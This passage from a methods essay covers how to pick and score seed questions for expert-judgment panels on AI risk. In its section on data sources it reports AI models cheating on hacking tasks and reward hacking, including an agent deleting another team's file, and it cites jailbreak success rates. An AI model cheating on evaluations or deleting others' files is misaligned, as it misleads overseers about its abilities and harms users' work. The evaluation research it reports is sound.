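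The problem is worst for small probabilities, which are common in risk models. Suppose a panelist gives 5% to events that happen 10% of the time, which would halve the estimated risk. If the panelist judges 20 such events and 2 happen, T is 0.8 and the accuracy is 0.36, too high to reveal the error. With 100 events, of which 10 happen, T is 4.1 and the accuracy is 0.04. Detecting the same twofold error in a stated probability of 1% takes about 490 events. A panel with time for only ten or twenty seeds can't be tested in this way.

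The analyst can sometimes turn a batch of yes-or-no questions into a single quantity. For example, the analyst can ask how many of 200 named companies will report a data breach next year, instead of asking about each company separately. This gives only one seed, but it can go into the ordinary test with the others.

### Which quantities make good seeds

Colson and Cooke say that seeds should not be almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, because performance on them does not predict an expert's performance in their own field. General-knowledge quizzes are still the easiest way to test people's ranges. Colson and Cooke cite a 1988 study in which Cooke, Mendel and Thijs gave experienced and inexperienced people both almanac questions and questions from the experienced group's field. The two groups did about equally well on the almanac questions, but not on the questions from the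 field.

One experiment from 1988 is weak support for a general rule. But Colson and Cooke also give a practical reason to avoid such questions: reviewers who don't believe the seeds are relevant to the targets will reject the weights. A security specialist could fairly object to losing influence over a risk estimate because of a question about Venice.

Hanea and Nane rank seeds by subject and timing. A seed can come from the same subject as the targets or a neighboring one, and its answer can become available only after the elicitation (a "prediction") or already exist (a "retrodiction"). They consider predictions from the same subject the most desirable, and retrodictions from a neighboring subject a last resort. Most studies use something in between.

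A prediction in this sense can be about the past, as long as nobody has published the answer yet. Hanea and Nane imagine a study in which one target is the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030. They suggest asking experts in November 2019 about the share in 2015–2018, a month before the World Health Organization's report on it. Confidential records can supply retrodictions from the same subject as the targets, such as *Salmonella* outbreaks in the Dutch provinces that the targets are about. No data existed on a new combination of parasite and oyster species, so analysts turned to a neighboring subject and asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster.

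The seeds in the Great Lakes study came close to the ideal resemblance to the targets. They were 2006 figures, such as commercial catches and spending on sport fishing, that were still unpublished at the time of the interviews. The targets were the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been in both years without the invasive species. Each target therefore differed from a seed only in the year, the absence of the invasive species, or both.

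An AI study could copy this design by using seeds about how often attackers pass a certain step today and targets about how often they would pass it with a more capable AI model. These seeds would test what panelists know about the current rate, but not how well they judge the difference AI makes. Testing that judgment requires results from uplift trials, which compare people working with and without an AI system. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of such trials, and Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before the results come out. If panelists made those predictions individually, an unpublished trial would provide the best kind of seeds. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become harder to obtain as attackers make AI part of their normal work, so seeds about such attacks may have to come from increasingly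 old records.

*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) shows how to write seeds when no suitable report is about to appear. The targets were future changes in food prices, and an independent facilitator based the seeds on past changes. For both, the panelists had to weigh everything that could push prices up or down, so the seeds tested the same kind of judgment as the targets. The experts also clarified and revised several of the target questions, and the analysts kept answers and weights anonymous. A weakness of these seeds is that past prices are usually public.

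Colson and Cooke suggest that one way to avoid this is to ask about unusual combinations or subgroups of existing data. Many security specialists will remember the headline figure from a well-known annual report on ransomware payments, but few will know the median payment by schools with fewer than 500 pupils. But if the subgroup contains only nine schools, the answer depends mostly on chance, and if the subgroup is very odd, expertise doesn't help. A sensible test is whether a specialist could give reasons to expect the subgroup to differ from the whole.

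Seeds should also have the same format as the targets. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that people who are good at one kind of judgment are good at another. They cite a couple of studies in which people who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. If most targets begin with "Given that the attackers have passed the previous step", some seeds should begin that way too.

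### Keeping the answers out of reach

Suppose a panelist looks up the answers to all ten seeds and gives ranges such as 49, 50 and 51 around each true value. If half the true values fall just below the medians and half just above, the counts in the four bins are 0, 5, 5 and 0, which gives a statistical accuracy of 0.55. The information score is about 3.2, so the combined score is about 1.8. On a two-person panel with Expert A, whose combined score was 0.27, this panelist would get 87% of the weight. An analyst couldn't tell from the accuracy score alone that the panelist had looked up the answers, because ten seeds are too few to show that the ranges contain the truth too often.

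This can happen even if panelists don't intend to cheat. SaferAI's experts made their estimates in their own time over several weeks, and many people now check things with an AI assistant out of habit. Before the study, the analyst should put each seed to several current AI assistants, with and without web search, and also try an ordinary search. If any of these turns up the answer, or a table from which a panelist could work it out, the analyst should replace the seed or narrow it to an unpublished subgroup. If the true value is confidential, the analyst should give the assistants only the question.

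Analysts can also have panelists answer retrodictions in a supervised session, and the original version of the classical model recommended face-to-face interviews. Supervision matters less with true predictions, so the analyst can let panelists use AI assistants on both seeds and targets. The scores then measure how well each person does with those tools. Banning the assistants for the seeds but allowing them for the targets would be a mistake, since the scores would not reflect how panelists work on the targets. Afterwards, the analyst should look for panelists whose ranges are far narrower on the seeds than on the targets, and ask them why.

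The briefing material could also leak the answers to the seeds, which Hanea and Nane warn it must not contain. Murray and colleagues give their experts as much context as they can, including base rates, incident reports and similar historical cases. This helps with the targets, but the same kinds of figures make good seeds. The analyst can withhold some of them until the panel has answered the seeds, then provide the full briefing before the panel turns to the targets.

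### Drafting the questions

The analyst can draft the seeds in five steps.

1. *Write the target first*, as a frequency or another quantity. Then look for records of the same quantity at a different time, in a different place or under different conditions.
2. *Define the unit, population, dates and source.* The source matters because, as participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe pointed out, reports of harm from cyberattacks vary widely between sources. A seed should ask what a named source recorded, so that it has only one right answer.
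3. *Pilot the questions.* Hanea and Nane recommend consulting a couple of experts in the field, who then can't join the panel. Where experts are as scarce as in SaferAI's study, the analyst might ask people who have declined to take part, since some of them may still be willing to spare an hour. The analyst should ask them to explain each question in their own words.
4. *Check for leaks*, with search engines and AI assistants, shortly before the panel meets.
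5. *Fix the scoring rules in writing* before seeing any answers. They should state the cut-off, the type of weights, and which questions will use a logarithmic background range. They should also state what happens if a source publishes late, revises its figures or never publishes at all.

The scoring rules should also cover misunderstandings. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues had already seen the estimates when they excluded the two experts who had misread the question. They had good reason to, but in a study with performance weights, excluding experts this way could change the result a great deal. The analyst could instead have each panelist restate the question before answering, and correct any misreading then.

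Here is a bad seed for the node about backups:

> How likely are ransomware attackers to get to the backups?

It asks for the probability of an event, so it has no true value that the classical model can score. It doesn't say which companies or which years it means, and "get to" could mean finding the backups, opening them or destroying them. A panelist could also find several published answers, all different. Now suppose that a company that investigates cyberattacks agrees to share unpublished figures from its case files. The seed could become:

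> Between January and June 2026, this company closed 312 ransomware cases at businesses with 50 to 249 employees. In what percentage of them did its investigators record that the intruders had encrypted or deleted at least one backup? Please give your 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

The question now closely matches the target about intrusions in 2027 and has one answer, which panelists can't look up. The analyst should record the true percentage to one decimal place, so that it is unlikely to equal a panelist's median, which would put it in the lower bin.

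The seed covers only intrusions in the case files, while the target covers all intrusions. Businesses that can restore everything from their backups may never call in investigators, so the files probably overstate how often backups are lost. The seed is still fair, because it concerns only the files and a good panelist will allow for how cases get into them. But panelists who have just thought about the files may carry the higher figure over to the target, so the analyst should point out the change of population when the panel reaches it.

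## How many seeds are enough, and what a shared cause does to them

Most classical model studies use about ten seeds. Of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, each used between seven and 17. Ten seeds are often enough to reveal a panelist whose ranges are far too narrow, but rarely one whose ranges are only somewhat too narrow.

Three misses out of ten are weak evidence against a panelist, but five are strong evidence, because accurate ranges would produce that many only 0.2% of the time. The official accuracy score is more lenient than a simple count of misses. It tests for several kinds of error at once, so it takes more evidence of any one kind to fail a panelist. For example, a panelist with four misses, two above the range and two below, can still pass a cut-off of 0.05.

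### What ten seeds can tell apart

Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, considers a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain 60% of the true answers. This expert scores below 0.05 in 36% of cases with five seeds and in 54% with ten. The expert also has a 24% chance of outscoring an accurate colleague on five seeds and 14% on ten.

An accurate expert scores below 0.05 on ten seeds only about 3% of the time, which makes the severely overconfident expert about 17 times as likely to fail. Passing is much weaker evidence of accuracy than failing is of overconfidence, because the accurate expert is only about twice as likely to pass as the overconfident one.

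Milder overconfidence is harder to detect. An expert whose 90% ranges contain 80% of the true answers fails a ten-seed test only 12% of the time. By the usual approximation, it takes about 18 seeds to detect the severely overconfident expert four times in five, and about 120 to detect the milder one as often. No panel will answer 120 seeds, so the analyst has to accept that some panelists with good scores will have ranges that are somewhat too narrow.

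### How far one seed can move the weights

Accuracy falls steeply as misses add up, so a single seed can change an expert's score substantially. Without one of Expert B's six misses, B's accuracy would be 0.0085 instead of 0.0018, almost five times higher. That is still far below Expert A's accuracy, but among experts with similar scores, a factor of five can reverse the ranking.

This can happen even with many seeds. Cooke describes a European and American study, with eight experts and 23 seeds, of how material from nuclear accidents disperses in the atmosphere. With all the seeds included, one expert had 77% of the weight and another had 23%. When Cooke removed each seed in turn, the first expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% and the second's from 0% to 59%. Removing either of two particular seeds put the second expert ahead.

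Colson and Cooke computed weights on every possible subset of the seeds in 33 studies. The weights varied greatly between small subsets and became stable once the subsets contained about 70% of the seeds. This is a good reason not to base weights on only three or four seeds. It doesn't show that ten are enough, because large subsets of the same ten questions share most of their questions and are bound to give similar weights.

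The main study of seed numbers is by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014). For each of 62 studies, they set weights on every possible subset of the seeds and tested the pooled distribution on the rest. Performance weights were most likely to beat equal weights when the test set had five more seeds than the set used for weighting, which meant setting weights on between one and eight seeds. Colson and Cooke advise caution about concluding that a few seeds are enough, because weights from so few seeds are volatile. Eggstaff and colleagues also found that performance weights lost some of their advantage when set on very many seeds, but few of their studies had that many. Minor errors in their code, found after publication, affected a few cases.

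In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the number of seeds had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well performance weights did on seeds held back for testing. Each study had only seven to 17 seeds, so a real effect would have been hard to detect. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Cooke's Classical Model*, De Nooy (2025) removed each seed in turn from 49 studies. The accuracy of pools with item weights became steadier from about 17 seeds, but pools with optimized global weights showed no clear trend.

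Although these results don't establish a single right number, ten seeds seem a reasonable minimum, and 15 to 20 are better if the panelists have time. Both figures assume that the seeds are independent of one another.

### How one surprise can fail an accurate panelist

Suppose a panelist gives percentiles for the best AI score at the end of the year on each of ten benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Suppose also that the general pace of AI progress accounts for half the variance in each score, that factors specific to each benchmark account for the rest, and that the panelist's percentiles are right for every question.

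In about one year in fifteen, progress will be at least 1.5 standard deviations faster than expected. If it is 1.5 standard deviations faster, about 0, 1, 7 and 2 of the ten true answers will fall in the panelist's four bins, which gives an accuracy of 0.033. This low score comes from one piece of bad luck that affected all ten answers.

A colleague whose percentiles are all one standard deviation too high will have counts of about 0, 5, 5 and 0 in the same year, for an accuracy of 0.55. If the two experts' ranges are equally informative, the colleague gets 94% of the weight. In a year when progress matched expectations, the two scores would be reversed, so the ten seeds mostly measure who was right about the pace of progress in one year.

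Such surprises happen in AI. If the Forecasting Research Institute had asked about ten tests like the virology one, the answers would probably have surprised most participants in the same direction.

In *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2016) defends scoring experts as if the seeds were independent. He argues that an expert who would widen their ranges after seeing the first few true answers is still learning, and that whoever commissions the study wants experts who don't need to learn from it. On this view, independence is a requirement for a good expert, and the analyst doesn't have to assume that the expert believes the seeds are independent.

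This is a fair demand when a panelist could have known better, but not when the surprise was impossible to foresee. Yuri Calleo's *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* describes an ideal expert who knows exactly how the seeds are related and states the correct percentiles for each. The true answers still tend to fall on the same side of this expert's medians, so the chi-square formula gives too low a probability and the expert looks less accurate than they are.

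Calleo also simulated accurate experts answering seeds with various degrees of dependence. When the seeds were independent, 3% to 6% of the experts scored below 0.05, close to the intended 5%. With the strongest dependence he tried, 14% scored below 0.05 on ten seeds, 39% on 30 and 68% on 100. More seeds made the problem worse because each one added to the apparent evidence against the experts but provided little new information.

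### The design effect

The *design effect*, a term from survey statistics, is the factor by which dependence increases the variance of the bin frequencies, averaged over the four bins. The *effective number of seeds* is the number of independent seeds that would carry the same information:

effective number = N / design effect.

If all pairs of seeds have the same correlation ρ, Calleo's formula for the usual three percentiles is approximately

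design effect = 1 + (N − 1) × (0.271ρ + 0.214ρ² + 0.150ρ³).

Here ρ is the correlation between the panelist's surprises, not between the true answers themselves. Two benchmark scores may rise together every year, but if the panelist expected the rise, it doesn't count. The formula gives these effective numbers:

| Correlation | 10 seeds | 20 seeds | 40 seeds | 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 13 | 19 | 26 |
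| 0.25 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The ten benchmark questions, with a correlation of 0.5, therefore give about as much information as three independent ones. Writing another thirty of the same kind would add the equivalent of only one more independent question.

### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is to divide the test statistic T by the design effect before converting it to a probability. Excalibur and Anduryl can do this through a setting called calibration power, which the analyst sets to 1 divided by the design effect. Analysts have used this setting as a rule of thumb to raise very low scores, although the method's procedures guide discourages using it to steer results. Calleo's analysis gives a statistical reason for choosing a particular value.

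Experts A and B had test statistics of 1.50 and 15.0. A design effect of 2 halves these to 0.75 and 7.5, so their accuracies become 0.86 and 0.057. Multiplying the accuracies by the experts' information scores of 0.39 and 1.45, then normalizing, gives weights of 0.80 and 0.20. The table shows the results for other design effects, without a cut-off.

| Design effect | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | A's weight | B's weight |
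|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.0018 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.018 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.057 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

With a cut-off of 0.05, B gets no weight at a design effect of 1.5 and 20% of the weight at 2. In the earlier example about screening DNA orders, B's increase in weight would move the pool's percentiles from about 20, 40 and 75 to about 20, 48 and 87.

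B probably doesn't deserve this much leniency. The true answers fell below B's range three times and above it three times. A shared surprise about the pace of progress would push the true answers in one direction, unless faster progress raises some answers and lowers others. B's record looks more like ordinary overconfidence, but the correction depends only on T, so it helps B as much as it would help someone with the same T whose six misses were all on one side. Calleo's more refined corrections also start from T. The analyst should therefore check the direction of the misses before accepting a large increase in anyone's score.

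A correction also can't supply the information that dependent seeds lack. In one of Calleo's simulations, with 30 independent seeds, the test detected 65% of experts whose ranges were about two-thirds of the correct width. With fairly strong dependence and a correction using the true design effect, it detected 34%. The corrected scores are fairer to accurate experts, but they also miss more inaccurate ones.

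Calleo also recomputed the scores in 45 published studies, with 453 experts, under several assumed design effects. Without a correction, 75% of the experts scored below 0.05. The share fell to 61% at a design effect of 1.5 and to 53% at 2. Dependence on this scale could explain some of the poor scores, but more than half of the experts would still score below 0.05. The optimized weights changed less, because one or two experts usually hold nearly all the weight. Still, a design effect of 2 moved more than 5% of the weight in 44% of the studies and gave a different expert the largest weight in 9%.

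### Estimating the design effect from real panels

Calleo estimated the design effect for three panels whose seeds repeated similar quantities across regions and periods. The first panel answered questions about political violence, and eight of its 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight parts of the world in 2016. The second covered terrorism and conflict, and the third covered oil markets and economic growth.

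He tagged each seed by quantity, region and period, and assumed that seeds that shared more tags were more strongly correlated. For each expert, he then ranked the seeds by how high the true answer fell within the expert's distribution, and checked whether seeds with similar tags had similar ranks. Using ranks keeps an expert's constant bias from looking like dependence, because even an expert who always guesses too low will have some seeds ranked higher than others.

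The last two columns of the table cover the expert in each panel whose result mattered most. The ranges show how the answers varied with Calleo's modeling choices.

| Panel | Seeds | Effective number | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 (8–15) | below 0.001 | 0.047 (0.011–0.100) |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 (10–15) | 0.015 | 0.079 (0.017–0.145) |
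| Oil and growth | 20 | 11 (8–14) | 0.011 | 0.107 (0.057–0.212) |

In the first two panels, whether the expert passed at 0.05 depended on the modeling choices. Only the expert on oil stayed above 0.05 throughout. The correction did not change the overall conclusion about any panel. For example, all 15 scored experts on political violence started below 0.001, and 14 remained far below 0.05.

The most important choice was how far the correlation could extend between seeds with different tags. The longest reach Calleo allowed kept fitting the data best, so his limit partly determined the answer. He needed some limit because, with only one set of true answers, no analysis of the panel's own data can fully separate a surprise that affects every seed from a bias that affects every answer.

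An analyst could collect old forecasts of AI benchmark scores and check whether the errors within each year tended to go in the same direction. The estimate would be rough because only a few years of such forecasts exist, but it would not depend on the panel being scored.

### Designing and reporting a seed set for AI

Avoiding dependence between seeds when writing them is better than correcting for it afterwards. For AI questions, it is useful to tag each seed with its quantity, AI system and period, because seeds with a tag in common may share a cause. The answers to questions about different benchmarks in the same year all depend on that year's pace of progress. The results of five uplift trials of the same model all depend on that model's strengths and weaknesses, even if one trial is about biology and another about hacking.

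Spreading seeds over different causes helps a great deal. If surprises have a correlation of 0.5 within a group of related seeds and none between groups, twelve seeds in one group are worth fewer than four independent ones, but twelve split into four groups of three are worth about eight.

An analyst could also mix questions whose answers rise with faster progress, such as benchmark scores, with questions whose answers fall, such as the cost of completing a task. With five of each and correlations of the same strength, the ten benchmark seeds would be worth seven or eight independent ones instead of three. But a panelist who always underestimates progress would guess too low on the scores and too high on the costs. These errors would balance, so the panelist might score well. The analyst needs to detect this bias if the target questions depend on the pace of progress.

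A practical procedure is as follows:

1. *Tag each seed* by quantity, system and period while drafting it.
2. *Spread the seeds over the tags.* As a rough guide, no more than a third of them should share any one tag. Questions about past years are often the easiest way to vary the period.
3. *Choose the design effects to report* before seeing any answers. The values 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 cover a useful range. Name one as the main assumption and give the reason for it.
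4. *Report the results under each design effect*: the effective number of seeds, and every panelist's accuracy and weight. Also report how many true answers fell above and below each panelist's median. If nearly the whole panel erred in the same direction, say that the cause could be a shared surprise or a shared bias.
5. *Keep related seeds together in cross-validation*, which means setting weights on some seeds and testing them on the rest. If seeds about the same year are in both groups, the test will favor panelists who happened to be right about that year.
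6. *Run the risk model with each set of weights.* If the final risk barely changes, the analyst can use the main assumption. If it changes substantially, the analyst should report the range of results, because the seeds can't settle which panelists deserve more weight.

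## Seeds for machine learning panelists

A machine learning panel estimates the nodes that depend on the AI system itself: what a model can do, how reliably it does it, how often its safeguards fail, and when a capability becomes cheap or open. "Open" means that the developer publishes the model's weights, so anyone can run the model and try to remove its protections. The biosecurity and cyber panels estimate what people then do with the model.

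| Node | Example of a target question | Matching seed |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | How long a hacking task will the best model of 2028 complete half the time? | The next published measurement of task length |
| How reliably it does it | In how many of 1,000 attempts will it finish a given ten-step task without an error? | A success rate from an evaluator's or a company's unpublished records |
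| How often safeguards fail | How many of 1,000 determined users will get a forbidden answer within a day? | The jailbreak rate of a model whose test results have not come out yet |
| When a capability becomes cheap or open | How many months after the best closed model will an open one match it? | The price or score of the best open model on a fixed date |

The seed for the last node uses a fixed date because a question that begins "when" may have no answer until long after the study ends.

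### How AI experts' recent forecasts turned out

Forecasts that AI experts have already made show how such seeds might behave. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about AI progress in 2025. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Most respondents had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the outcomes:

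| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: hacking challenges | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
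| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Ranges were optional, and on every question fewer than 40% of respondents gave a usable one. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly as intended, but only 65% did across the questions on revenue and public concern. An analyst who had used only benchmark seeds would have missed this overconfidence. Even on the benchmarks, individual respondents may have been poorly calibrated, since some people's overly wide ranges can balance other people's narrow ones.

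The errors went in both directions. The median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, partly because many respondents thought developers would avoid reporting high hacking scores. It was too low by almost half on revenue. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times, but revenue grew about 4.8 times in the year. The median forecast was three times too high on public concern.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Seeds might therefore separate these experts quite well.

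LEAP's experts have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks, as did participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

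A later LEAP question asked about the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Both forecasts will almost certainly be too low.

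AI Digest's respondents and LEAP's experts answered different questions in different years, and nearly all the benchmark answers depended on the general pace of progress, so the benchmark questions amount to only a few independent seeds. The results therefore don't show that AI Digest's respondents were better forecasters.

### Which of these questions would have made good seeds

SWE-bench Verified would have been a reasonable seed because it has 500 fixed problems and a clear unit, and nobody knew the answer in advance. Revenue would also have worked, and it exposed overconfidence that the benchmarks did not. But the analyst would have had to explain "annualized" more carefully and update the starting figure, which dated from August 2024. Revenue also has little to do with most nodes in a misuse model.

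OSWorld would have been a troublesome source for a seed question. A major update in July 2025 changed most of its tasks, and a tenth of its tasks rely on live data from the web. Epoch AI also raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which would have turned a hit into a miss for a panelist whose 95th percentile was 70%.

The FrontierMath question started from OpenAI's self-measured score of about 25% for its o3 model, but Epoch AI's tests determined the answer, and its best result for o3 was about 18.7%. The final RE-Bench score came from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher if tested. Respondents were therefore partly forecasting which models the evaluators would test.

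LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) had too few problems. One reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, so a difference of three problems made their forecast look five years too slow.

The survey's four yes-or-no questions, about whether OpenAI would raise its models' danger ratings, don't fit the classical model's test for quantities. One also has no answer, because OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025.

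### Where the answers come from

Developers report a model's test results in a *system card* when they release the model. The developer knows the results and chooses when to publish them. Its employees may also know them well beforehand, and many machine learning experts work at these companies. An employee who honestly answers a seed question about these results may reveal confidential information by giving a very narrow range. The analyst should excuse panelists from seeds about their own employer and compare panelists using the smaller number of seeds.

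Scores in system cards also depend on how the developer ran the tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but some of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. They passed only 26.1% without cheating. Anthropic reported a pass rate near 100% on Cybench in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, without checking for cheating. A seed question about the published score would still have one right answer, but a panelist could get it right and be wrong about what the model can do without cheating.

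Counts of misbehavior make worse seeds, because the developer decides what to disclose. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. A seed about the number of reports in 2027 would mostly test how well panelists guess OpenAI's disclosure policy.

*Held-out benchmarks* keep their questions private to prevent contamination, in which test questions or answers enter a model's training data. The organization that wrote the test holds the answer to the seed question and usually publishes it some time after a model's release. The First Proof test goes further by using new mathematics problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best model solved six of them in June 2026, but the test had only ten problems. Mistakes in private tests can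 also remain for a long time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so a seed has to name the version of the test.

METR holds the answers about time horizons and publishes them at irregular intervals. Its methods can change the figures considerably:

- METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, in some cases because the older ones were no longer available.
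- METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 50% reliability by 40%. Contamination is not the obvious explanation, since the high scores on those tasks seemed legitimate.
- Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

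In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Public trackers are convenient because they report many models in the same format. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, covering 17 benchmarks with private questions. One measures *reward hacking*, or cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a file another team was using. Reward hacking rates for four models from November ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These are averages over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan chose, so they don't show how often agents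 cheat in ordinary use. Panelists can look up every published figure, so only results for future models and unpublished breakdowns can serve as seeds.

Evaluators' unpublished results may be the best source of seed questions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks and found that all of them cheated. The institute presumably knows how often each model cheated on each type of task, and an analyst could ask it for one of these figures. The developer may also have a say in what is released. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The analyst should get written permission from both the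 evaluator and the developer before the panel meets.

### How quickly a seed goes stale

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that they have more recently doubled every four months. At that rate, a horizon grows by 19% in one month, 68% in three months and eightfold in a year. If an analyst writes a seed in January for a panel that meets in April, the starting figure will be badly outdated by the time the panelists see it. AI Digest's organizers updated their figures several weeks into the survey, and some respondents still reasoned from an old score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified when the best was about 72%.

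News can also arrive while panelists are answering. OpenAI announced o3 while AI Digest's survey was open. Before the announcement, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual outcome, and afterwards it was about 10% above. Scoring early and late respondents together rewards people for answering late. A panel should answer these seeds within a day or two, and the analyst should record the time of each answer.

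Long-range seeds can become outdated within months. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning, with medians of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated the figure for that model, which OpenAI released later in 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The plausible range was wider, from 8 minutes to an hour, because the model came close to solving the whole set of tasks. Once models reach the top of a scale, a seed based on that scale can't distinguish between panelists.

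It makes sense to draft the wording early and fill in model names, versions and current scores in the last week. The correct answers should be available within about three months. Older results can serve as retrodictions if they come from unpublished records, but they test how well a panelist understood earlier models.

### What a benchmark seed leaves untested

A panelist can forecast benchmark scores well by extending a trend and knowing when companies release models. But an AI risk model usually depends on how much useful work an AI system does outside the test. In METR (2025), experts and superforecasters agreed that they would learn little from above-human scores on RE-Bench about whether AI would greatly speed up AI research, because many already expected such scores by 2027.

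Recent comparisons suggest a large gap between benchmark results and performance on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organization's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that difference may come from how each company defines a task, but a panelist who ignored the difference could greatly overestimate a node.

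The analyst should therefore take some of the seeds, perhaps a third, from records of actual use. Benchmark seeds are still useful for nodes about test performance and for finding panelists who consistently underestimate progress.

### Five example seeds

These are illustrations for a panel that meets on January 15, 2027.

**Task length**

> On March 31, 2027, what will be the longest time horizon at 80% reliability, in hours, on METR's public page? Count only models that METR measured with the task set in use on January 15.

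This seed closely matches a node about what models can do, but METR may publish nothing new by the deadline or may replace the tasks. Panelists can also score well on it by extending a public trend, which an AI assistant can do for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that the assistant might do it very well.

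**Safeguards**

> For the first Anthropic model that Gray Swan adds to its Biological Misuse Safeguards benchmark between January 16 and April 15, 2027, what percentage will the tracker show as the chance of a break within one attempt?

Gray Swan had 78 model reports in early December but results on this benchmark for only 54 models, so the answer may never appear. Three models from November scored between 2.9% and 6.2%, and experts who know these figures may all give similar ranges. A determined user also tries more than once. If each attempt succeeded independently 2.9% of the time, 24 attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a panelist may judge the single-attempt rate well without knowing how repeated attempts change the chance of success.

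**Developers' own results**

> For the first model that OpenAI releases between January 16 and March 31, 2027, by how many percentage points will OpenAI's published FrontierMath score exceed Epoch AI's? The comparison uses each organization's first score for the same version and set of problems. The answer can be negative.

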